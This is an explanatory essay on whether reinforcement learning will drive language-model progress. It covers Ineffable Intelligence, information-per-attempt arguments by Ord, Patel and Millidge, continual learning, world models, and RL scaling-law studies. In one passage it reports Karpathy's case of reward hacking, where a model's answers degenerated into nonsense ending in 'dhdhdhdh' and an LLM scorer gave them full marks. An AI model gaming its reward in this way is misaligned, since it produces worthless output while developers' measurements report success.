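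The company was incorporated in November 2025, and Silver became a director on January 16, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), from the law firm that advised the company, gives a valuation of $5.1 billion and calls the round Europe's largest seed financing. The British government's Sovereign AI fund also invested and is providing access to national supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its NVIDIA chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). In September it added six people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’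 hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026).

The money shows that investors take Silver seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the method works. As of November 2026, Ineffable had published no paper, benchmark result or demonstration, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. FutureSearch reports that Silver has predicted "extremely strong evidence" for the approach by about October 2027. It puts the chance of no headline result by the end of 2028 at 25%, and thinks a result would most likely come in games or simulated environments. Success there would not immediately threaten language models, and Silver doesn't seem to be trying to do that. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* quotes him as saying that language, video and code "are in good hands".

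Ineffable's agents will learn in "crucibles", large simulated worlds with physics and millions of interacting agents. Silver's plan conflicts with the view of Sutton, his former co-author, that any simulator people write is far too small. In 2025, the two wrote that earlier RL agents had failed to cross the gap from simulation to reality. Ineffable is betting that a rich enough simulation will produce skills that transfer to the real world.

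### What people supplied to the successful systems

AlphaZero is the main evidence for learning without human data, but this evidence is often overstated. AlphaGo Zero shows that a Go program trained without human examples can end up stronger than one trained with them. However, AlphaGo Master, which still used human data, had already made most of the Elo gain, from about 3,700 to over 5,000, that Huang and Lin attribute to removing human games.

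Minecraft is a less orderly test, because the player sees only part of a large world and must gather materials and make tools in the right order. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built a system called Dreamer that learns a world model and practices inside it. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025), they reported that it learned to collect diamonds without human demonstrations. Researchers have also used RL to develop parts of RL itself. Kahn notes that Junhyuk Oh, now at Ineffable, was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. In his 2025 work at DeepMind, a computer found a learning rule that beat the human-designed ones on Atari games.

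All these systems started with something that people had provided:

| System | What it found for itself | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | How to play Go, chess and shogi | Exact rules and a final score |
| AlphaProof | About 100 million formal proofs | About 100,000 human proofs and a proof checker |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Longer reasoning that checks itself | A pretrained model and problems with known answers |
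| Dreamer | How to collect diamonds in Minecraft | Rewards for 12 milestones on the way, and blocks that break faster than normal |
| Oh's rule-finding system | A rule for training agents | Games with scores, and a method for improving the rule |

Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work as signs that the era of experience has begun. Both are better evidence for using RL after training on human data than for replacing human data with RL. AlphaZero and Dreamer learned without human examples, but they did so in games, where they could score some points early on.

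### The first reward

Open-ended language tasks rarely offer such early points. If a model chose among 100,000 tokens at random, its chance of producing a specific five-token answer would be 1 in 10²⁵. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about 300 million years on average. If a thousand different wordings were acceptable, it would still take 300,000 years. Until then, every reward would be zero and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. This is why RL on language models has always started from a pretrained one. Patel argued to Sutton that imitation lets a model get some answers right, and RL can then build on those.

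Sutton's reply to the problem of rare rewards was temporal difference learning, one of his own inventions. The agent learns a value function *V*, which predicts its eventual success, and after each step it computes

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

where *r* is any reward received at that step. The founder of a startup may wait ten years for a payoff. But if winning the first customer raises the estimated chance of success from 10% to 15%, then *δ* is +0.05, and the steps that led to the customer are reinforced at once. This works well when success is rare but does occur. If it never occurs, *r* is always zero, the agent learns to predict zero everywhere, and *δ* is zero too.

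He had a better answer for that case. He told Patel that an agent learns from more than reward, because everything it senses can teach it how the world responds to its actions. He would also reward it for understanding its environment better. An agent could learn a good deal this way before its first success, then use its world model to plan how to achieve it. Dreamer gives this some support, since it learns its model largely from what it sees, though it also received those 12 milestone rewards.

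Ineffable's simulated worlds may offer another way around the problem. Self-play gives even beginners some wins, and the company hopes that communication and trade will emerge from simple objectives. But any language that emerged would be the agents' own, so they would still have to learn a human language to do most human work, presumably from people or their writing. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data overlap. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience.

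Patel thinks the contrast between learning from human data and learning from experience is too sharp. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that imitation is "continuous with and complementary to" RL, and that a model of what people say can help an agent learn how the world works. The mathematics of training supports him to some extent. In pretraining, each update raises the probability of the token that a person wrote. In simple RL, the update has the same form, but the model chose the token, and the advantage determines how much its probability rises or falls. Imitation is then like RL on actions that someone else chose and marked as good. Sutton objected that nobody supplies such targets in ordinary life, where a learner has to try things and see what happens.

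He granted Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start there become locked into it and lose to people using methods that scale better. Language model developers don't look locked in so far. If Scale AI's account of its business is typical, they are moving quickly toward RL while still building on pretrained models.

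## The view that the next advance must come from somewhere else

Some researchers think developers expect too much from RL, and they give four reasons. Models may learn too little from each attempt during RL. They may need to keep learning after release. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may be the wrong foundation. Pretraining may also still produce large gains. Some of these reasons conflict, since someone who wants to replace the transformer has little interest in pretraining a better one. Nearly all of these researchers think RL has some use, but most doubt it will be the main source of progress.

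### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much RL can teach a model, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then sees the real one. Picking out one token from about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token can't teach more than that. Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. A model well into its training can also guess a good deal from the preceding text, which Ord estimated leaves about 3 bits per token to learn.

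In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a model learns at most one bit from each attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and an updated version used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an attempt needs a million tokens, which would make the difference about three-million-fold. The gap widens as developers train on longer tasks.

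Even one bit is the best case, as Patel showed in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of *p*. Seeing the answer teaches

−log₂ p

bits, while learning only whether a guess was right teaches, on average, at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from learning whether a guess was right |
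|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A weak model learns almost nothing from one more failure. Patel also argued from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in *p* takes about the same amount of compute, so RL has little to offer for most of a model's improvement.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He called RL "sucking supervision through a straw", because training uses one final result to reinforce every token of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. A person who had solved the problem would review the solution and work out which parts were good.

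The obvious remedy is to score each step, but the scorer is usually another language model, which makes reward hacking more likely. In a case Karpathy described, the answers turned into nonsense that ended in "dhdhdhdh", and the scorer gave them full marks. Even so, he considers RL better than the pure imitation that came before it. He expects language models to need perhaps three to five more major changes to their training algorithms.

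### Why one bit can be enough

If information per token were all that mattered, RL on language models would hardly work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed the current state of training with three people who train models. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill heads model training at Baseten.

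According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the conversation, Millidge argued that the one bit from RL is a much cleaner signal than the many bits from imitation. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match every token of an example, although most of the tokens have little to do with why the answer was right. RL trains it only on whether the answer was right.

He had already set out this argument in July, in the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labelled speculative. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces large gains within ten, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. His most useful comparison is with a model repeatedly fine-tuned on its own successful attempts, which receives a signal on every token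 yet improves less than it would through RL. The number of bits therefore can't fully explain how much a model improves.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests one reason. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers use the same notation, their effects on the notation roughly cancel out. If only the two right answers check a special case, both make that check more likely. Fine-tuning on the two right answers would reinforce the notation as well as the check. Over enough examples the irrelevant effects should average out under either method, but GRPO removes some of the noise immediately.

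Millidge went too far in calling RL's bit "all signal". The bit may be accurate, but RL still spreads it over thousands of tokens, including the wrong turns Karpathy described, and Millidge conceded in a footnote that the signal can vary a lot between attempts. Schulman also recalled a feeling in OpenAI's early days that next-token prediction would fail for much the same reason, because the important parts of a text were such a small share of it that noise would drown them out. Next-token prediction worked anyway, and abstract arguments about noise, like those about bits, have a poor record of predicting which methods will succeed.

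The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Millidge accepts that RL gives a model little information to learn from, and thinks that it succeeds only when a strong model needs a small, precise change and that it couldn't teach a language from scratch. Ord accepts that his figures are upper limits and that some bits of information are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment, for example, is of very little use.

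Ord also argues that pretraining taught models thousands of things their developers didn't have in mind, whereas RL mostly improves the skills developers choose to train. DeepMind's early Atari programs became superhuman at individual games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects RL to produce fewer unexpected abilities like those that appeared with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

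In his reply, Millidge agrees that RL doesn't generalize very far, but he thinks the same is true of pretraining, which only seems to generalize further because its text covers so many subjects. If he is right, a sufficiently varied collection of RL environments might provide much of the missing breadth. Ord's argument would then be a reason to expect uneven progress from RL, but a much weaker reason to expect little progress.

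Patel has since become more favorable to RL on this point. In June 2026 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning few bits per sample may be an advantage, because RL changes a model only as much as the task requires. That matters a lot when a model has to learn something new without forgetting what it already knows.

### Learning on the job

The same June essay argues that continual learning will be the next big breakthrough. Much of the most valuable information becomes available only after release: how a particular organization works, what people ask the model to do, and which mistakes it makes in real use. Developers cannot put all of this into replayable training tasks. Patel estimated that laboratories use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model.

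Keeping all of it in the model's context, as some optimists propose, takes a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes its weights occupy. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into those weights, at about 0.075 bits per token. Patel thinks people also compress what they learn, and that losing the details helps them generalize. But he doesn't think memory is the main obstacle, because newer designs already use less of it.

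The harder problem is updating the weights from very little data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its autocomplete model from more than 400 million requests a day, all of which provide the same kind of data about which suggested edits programmers accept. One user's week of work provides far too little data for ordinary training.

Patel's main candidate for a solution is on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. Here both are copies of the same model, and "on-policy" means that the student learns from text it writes itself. The method works as follows:

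1. The model works through a long session with a user, which leaves its context full of files, corrections and failed attempts.
2. One copy, the teacher, keeps that context. The other copy, the student, starts without it.
3. The student attempts a task from the same job.
4. At every token the student writes, the teacher reads the same text, together with the session, and computes how likely it would have been to write that token.
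5. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student gradually learns to do without the context.

A common way to score each token is

score = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

Suppose a company uses its own command to run its software tests. The student gives the usual command a probability of 90% and the company's command 10%. The teacher has seen the usual command fail, so it gives the usual command 5% and the company's command 95%. If the student writes the usual command, the score is log(0.05 / 0.90), or about −2.9. If it writes the company's command, the score is log(0.95 / 0.10), or about +2.3. Training therefore makes the student less likely to write the usual command and more likely to write the company's, without anyone checking whether the task succeeded.

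This means the method, unlike RLVR, doesn't need a checkable result and provides a signal at every token. It also avoids a weakness of fine-tuning on a record of the session, which would teach the model to recite what happened rather than to do the job better. However, if the teacher drew the wrong lessons from the session, the student will learn them too. The feedback also becomes less useful once the student makes an error, because the rest of its answer follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel suggested that the teacher could rewrite the answer from that point on.

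O'Neill raised a more serious problem in September. According to 张, he said that both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. RL changes the weights very little, so it preserves more of the model's general ability but adds little new knowledge. Patel had hoped that self-distillation would combine RL's small, targeted changes with a much richer signal. If O'Neill is right, that combination fails when a model has to keep learning for months.

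Patel also proposed "dreaming", a more speculative method in which a model would build a simulation of the work it has encountered, practice in it, and update its weights. He cites EfficientZero as a precedent. This successor to MuZero would probably beat a human beginner at an Atari game if both had two hours to learn it. It learns this quickly by playing dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. A company's work is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and dreaming, if it worked, would be a success for RL.

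Patel expects that by the end of 2027, an agent will work alongside a person for a full week, and the person will then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the model would distill what it learned into its weights. It would become good at tasks close to those it trained on, then at tasks close to those, and so on. He expects models to improve mainly through use by then, rather than mainly through training before release.

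RL is essential to this forecast because it makes the agent competent enough to deploy. Even the thumbs up is a very coarse kind of reward. Patel therefore denies only that RL before release will remain the main driver of progress.

Developers appear to be moving in this direction. O'Neill said that Cursor evaluates its Composer model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved, but this updates one shared model and doesn't learn each user's job. All three of Patel's guests expected the interval between releases to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours. Millidge doubted that a developer could keep training one base model indefinitely, since its progress eventually levels off, which is why laboratories keep training new ones.

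### New architectures and world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects more of the present approach. Before he left Meta, he said that larger language models alone won't reach human-level AI, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA).

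A language model predicts the next token itself, and a video model may predict every pixel. JEPA compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts the description of what is missing. If a video shows a car approaching a junction, JEPA can ignore the exact movement of leaves and predict where the car will go. In one test, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command.

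LeCun wants to pair this kind of world model with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. The agent could then simulate several actions before choosing one. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to work on this.

This view challenges language models much more than it challenges RL and search, because an agent that compares imagined actions before it moves is doing search, as MuZero did. Hassabis also wants to combine a world model with planning, but he expects Gemini to provide the world model.

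Language models may already have an internal model of the world. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. But a later study showed that a model can predict well without an accurate picture of the world. It found that a transformer that predicted New York driving directions almost perfectly had an internal map full of impossible routes.

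Purpose-built world models are still at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey develops them, told Transformer that they were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a language model from 2019. They also need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Even if LeCun is right about the long run, world models are unlikely to replace language models in the next generation or two.

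Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. In his view, the basic problem is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

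Sutskever doesn't expect better RL to solve this. He expects developers to give language models value functions like those in Sutton's temporal difference learning, if they haven't already. But he thinks these would only make RL more efficient, because a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly.

Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. Our ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, so we may be born with much of what they require. But our ancestors never needed to write software, and people still learn to do it reliably from far less data than a model needs. Sutskever took this as a sign that people have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about what the method was but couldn't discuss them. He also acknowledged that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the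 method harder to copy.

That secrecy makes his position difficult to assess. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion at the time of the interview. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might be about to unveil its first product. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that it had gained that access a month earlier. None of this is evidence that his ideas work. But he did give a good reason why a small company could make such a discovery. The original transformer experiments used no more than 64 graphics processors, equivalent to about two 2025 processors.

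O'Neill doubts that transformers trained with RL are close to the best learner a chip could run. He compared AI progress with Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, which looked smooth but depended on many separate inventions. Similarly, he said, RL kept AI progress going when pretraining began to give diminishing returns. If the next step needs another such invention, today's methods may not be able to find it.

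Many people expect AI systems to do this research themselves. O'Neill thinks AI can automate research with a clear objective, which he distinguished from research that has to find a new one. Alec Radford of OpenAI was doing the second kind when he chose to train GPT to predict text, because he wasn't improving a score the field had already agreed on. O'Neill expected AI to take five to ten years to make AI researchers ten times as productive, while Schulman and Millidge expected it to take two years.

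Patel asked whether the next such idea would be harder to find than any since 2012. He said it would be strange if progress continued as it has since then and AI still didn't overtake people at research and development, especially in the next few years. Millidge thought heavy regulation was more likely than a technical limit to stall progress. O'Neill's doubt is compatible with RL driving progress for several more years, because he was answering a question about what might prevent superintelligence by 2036.

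A new architecture wouldn't necessarily reduce the role of RL either. RL can train any network that outputs probabilities for actions. AlphaZero's network, for example, was not a transformer. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. If he finds a better one, OpenAI could still pretrain it on text and then apply RL.

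### More from pretraining

The case for pretraining rests partly on how little information RL provides per attempt. A better base model succeeds more often, so it can learn more from each attempt. If its chance of success rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the most it can learn from a right-or-wrong reward rises nearly sixfold, from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. Better pretraining therefore also makes RL more effective. This argument concerns which stage limits progress and doesn't imply that laboratories should abandon RL.

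Millidge gave the most specific support for this view from someone who trains models. According to 张, he said midtraining on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to where it will be after RL. Midtraining, like pretraining, is next-token prediction. If his estimate holds at the largest laboratories, people credit RL with a good deal of progress that comes from imitation.

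But the text that a model imitates in midtraining may itself come from a model trained with RL. Schulman observed that many open models have begun to write like Anthropic's Claude because they learn from its output. A model that imitates the reasoning of an RL-trained model gains some of what that model learned through RL. Part of Millidge's 80% may therefore be the result of earlier RL.

The public evidence about the leading laboratories is more limited. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for Gemini, but he was relying on what people had written on Twitter. Transformer reports that most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving frontier models in the near term. Their expectation supports scaling in general, which now includes RL, but provides little evidence about pretraining in particular.

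Ord is less optimistic about pretraining. OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then roughly tenfold again for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. The retirement may be a sign that the extra training helped little, but a company can also retire a better model because it is expensive to run.

The supply of good text may be a more lasting limit. Sutskever pointed out that the data is finite, and that developers who run out will need a new recipe for pretraining or something else. More of the same text also helps less late in training. Patel gives the example of a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". No amount of training can teach a model how it ends, but training on such sentences still changes its weights.

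Models can write more training text themselves, but Karpathy warned that this text has too little variety. A model that reflects on the same chapter ten times writes much the same thing each time, and too much training on the results makes the model worse. He would like pretraining to include a stage in which a model reasons through what it reads and reconciles it with what it has already learned, but doing that without losing variety is still a research problem.

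## Whether more reinforcement learning compute keeps paying off

Developers need measurements to tell how much a model will improve with ten times more RL, because they can't work it out by counting the bits in a reward. The best-known measurements come from OpenAI, which published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME when it announced the model in September 2024. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute. Both showed roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, meaning that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor.

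### The slope of OpenAI's curves

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from inference compute and RL compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as much to the score, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

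That figure is rounded. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,300 times more compute. In a later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of both o1 and o3, the score on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, which implies about 7,400 times more compute for a 60-point gain. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they cover only one company's models and one kind of mathematics test.

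RL makes long reasoning useful, so more RL and more inference are not really alternatives. Ord illustrated this by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor. RL raised the score only a little at the same answer length, but it also let the model make good use of about 30 times more tokens, which raised the score much further. The developer pays for those longer answers every time someone uses the model.

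Adding RL was cheap while it was a small part of training. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that cost, or 5.5-fold. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected that increasing RL by another 10 or 100 times would bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

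He also estimated that RL compute would have to grow another millionfold to match one step between GPT generations, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate is much less secure because it combines several rough ones. Each GPT step used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000 times, or three tenfold increases, for the same benefit, and RL would need twice as many tenfold increases. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the required growth would fall from a millionfold to about 30,000-fold.

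The small amount of information in each reward doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL were 1,000 times less efficient than another method at every stage, its line would be further to the right but just as steep. The line flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, which can happen when answers grow longer but still receive only one reward each.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to this argument from Epoch AI, a research organization that follows trends in AI, accepts that extra inference often costs less than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by making long outputs useful. But it calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the o1 charts have no numbers on their compute axes and the lines are based on few points. The small number of points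 is the more serious problem, since OpenAI also published a version of the charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range.

Epoch AI also expects the slope to have improved since o1. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small share of the cost, and later work at smaller scale has more than doubled the slope by changing the algorithm. The cost of using the models is falling too. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, although some of the cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

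Falling prices are a good reason to think users will be able to afford long reasoning, but they don't show that the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute will achieve more than the last one did.

### Predicting a long run from a short one

Pretraining has scaling laws, which let a developer train several small models, fit a curve to the results, and predict how a much larger model will do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent for RL. The group, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Most of its runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly tested the model on them, with 16 attempts at each. The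 pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

- *C* is the compute spent on RL so far, and *R* is the resulting pass rate.
- *R₀* is the pass rate at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.21 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with an exponent *B* of 1. At *C_mid* the pass rate is 0.21 + 0.40/2, or 0.41. At ten times that compute it is 0.21 + 0.40/1.1, or about 0.57, and at a hundred times it is about 0.61. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint adds 16 percentage points and the second adds only 3. Most exponents in the real runs were nearer 2, which makes the curve flatten sooner.

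The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and got a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the prediction. They also fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same part of the run, and it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

This is a strong result, but the second half of the run was easier to predict than the first. According to the fitted curve, the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, and doubling the compute brought it to about 98%. The run is therefore better evidence that the method can predict where gains level off than that it can forecast a large improvement.

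The team's training recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. In a comparison with four published recipes, including those of DeepSeek and the Chinese company MiniMax, it had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. Some methods that looked better early on ended up lower, and the run modelled on DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. So a developer who compares methods only in short runs can pick the wrong one.

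The ceiling also moved when the team changed the setup while keeping the recipe:

| Setup | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL run | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so these differences are probably real. The larger model overtook the smaller one's performance using a sixth as much RL compute. In an early comparison, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though it made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place. If rounding errors can lower the ceiling that much, the ceiling reflects the particular training setup at least as much as it reflects RL.

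### When the ceiling is out of sight

A developer who stops a run early may not be able to tell whether it has a ceiling at all. In the middle of its rise, a sigmoid looks almost exactly like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Here is the invented model from above next to a straight line through its first three points:

| Compute, as a multiple of *C_mid* | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
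| 1/3 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 27 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The first three measurements alone are consistent with either forecast. The same may be true of the lines for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Ord presumes are the middle of a larger S-curve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both forms on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. Both forms fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off and the straight line predicted too much improvement. A fairly small change in the training data changed which forecast was right. The predictions were also less reliable for coding and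 planning tests than for mathematics.

According to the same paper, Meta has reported straight-line gains during the RL training of its Muse Spark model. That is encouraging for Meta over the range it covers, but it can't rule out a later plateau. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the sigmoid to a system that learns to prove theorems. Since nobody can observe the true ceiling, the paper sensibly uses the fitted ceiling as an additional measurement, not as a substitute for a long run.

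### How pretraining changes the return on RL

All of these curves start from a pretrained model. A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and testing many divisions on large language models would be extremely expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, because small models can learn to play it reasonably well and a program can check every move.

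They followed the usual stages of language-model training:

1. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess.
2. They fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These continuations came from a pretrained model and were arranged as a tree, so the models learned to do a kind of search within their own output.
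3. They used GRPO to train the models on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every correct move in the solution, and 0 otherwise.

The last stage used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each at several points in its pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen, turned out to be a very good predictor of the score after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 in strength at low RL compute and 0.99 at high RL compute. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined both effects in one law:

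R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the RL compute. *C_ref* is a reference amount of RL compute, *f(L)* is the score at that amount, and *g(N, T)* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount and gains 4 points per tenfold increase. Another model, pretrained for longer, scores 46% and gains 5. With a hundredth of the reference compute, they would score 32% and 36%. The model with longer pretraining would already lead by 4 points, and its lead would grow to 6 at the reference amount because it gains more from each tenfold increase.

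The law is a straight line because most runs were too short to show a plateau. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to estimate a ceiling, and pretraining loss also predicted that ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore present the slope as a local trend and warn that it shrinks when a model has nearly mastered the test.

With small budgets, it was best to use almost all the compute for pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for weak pretraining. RL's best share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model. When the team used the law to estimate the best split for each model size, RL's share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

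If every tenfold increase in compute added 15 points when used for pretraining and 5 when used for RL, the best share of compute for RL would be 5/(15 + 5), or 25%, whatever the budget. That share rises when pretraining starts to add less, as it did for each model of fixed size. By the same arithmetic, the shallow slope of OpenAI's RL curve is a reason to use less compute for RL than for something with a steeper slope, but RL's best share is still well above zero.

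### Better first answers, little gain over 16 attempts

The results above are for a single attempt (pass@1), and they differ when a model gets 16 attempts and needs only one to succeed (pass@16). The 20-million-parameter model's pass@16 improved quickly at first and then more slowly. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

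To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Both effects became more common as the puzzles got harder.

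Three invented puzzles show how these changes can raise pass@1 and leave pass@16 where it was:

| Puzzle | Success in one attempt, before and after RL | At least one success in 16, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct move strengthened | 50% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Hard, correct move found | 1% → 10% | 15% → 81% |
| Hard, wrong move strengthened | 10% → 1% | 81% → 15% |
| Average | 20% → 34% | 65% → 65% |

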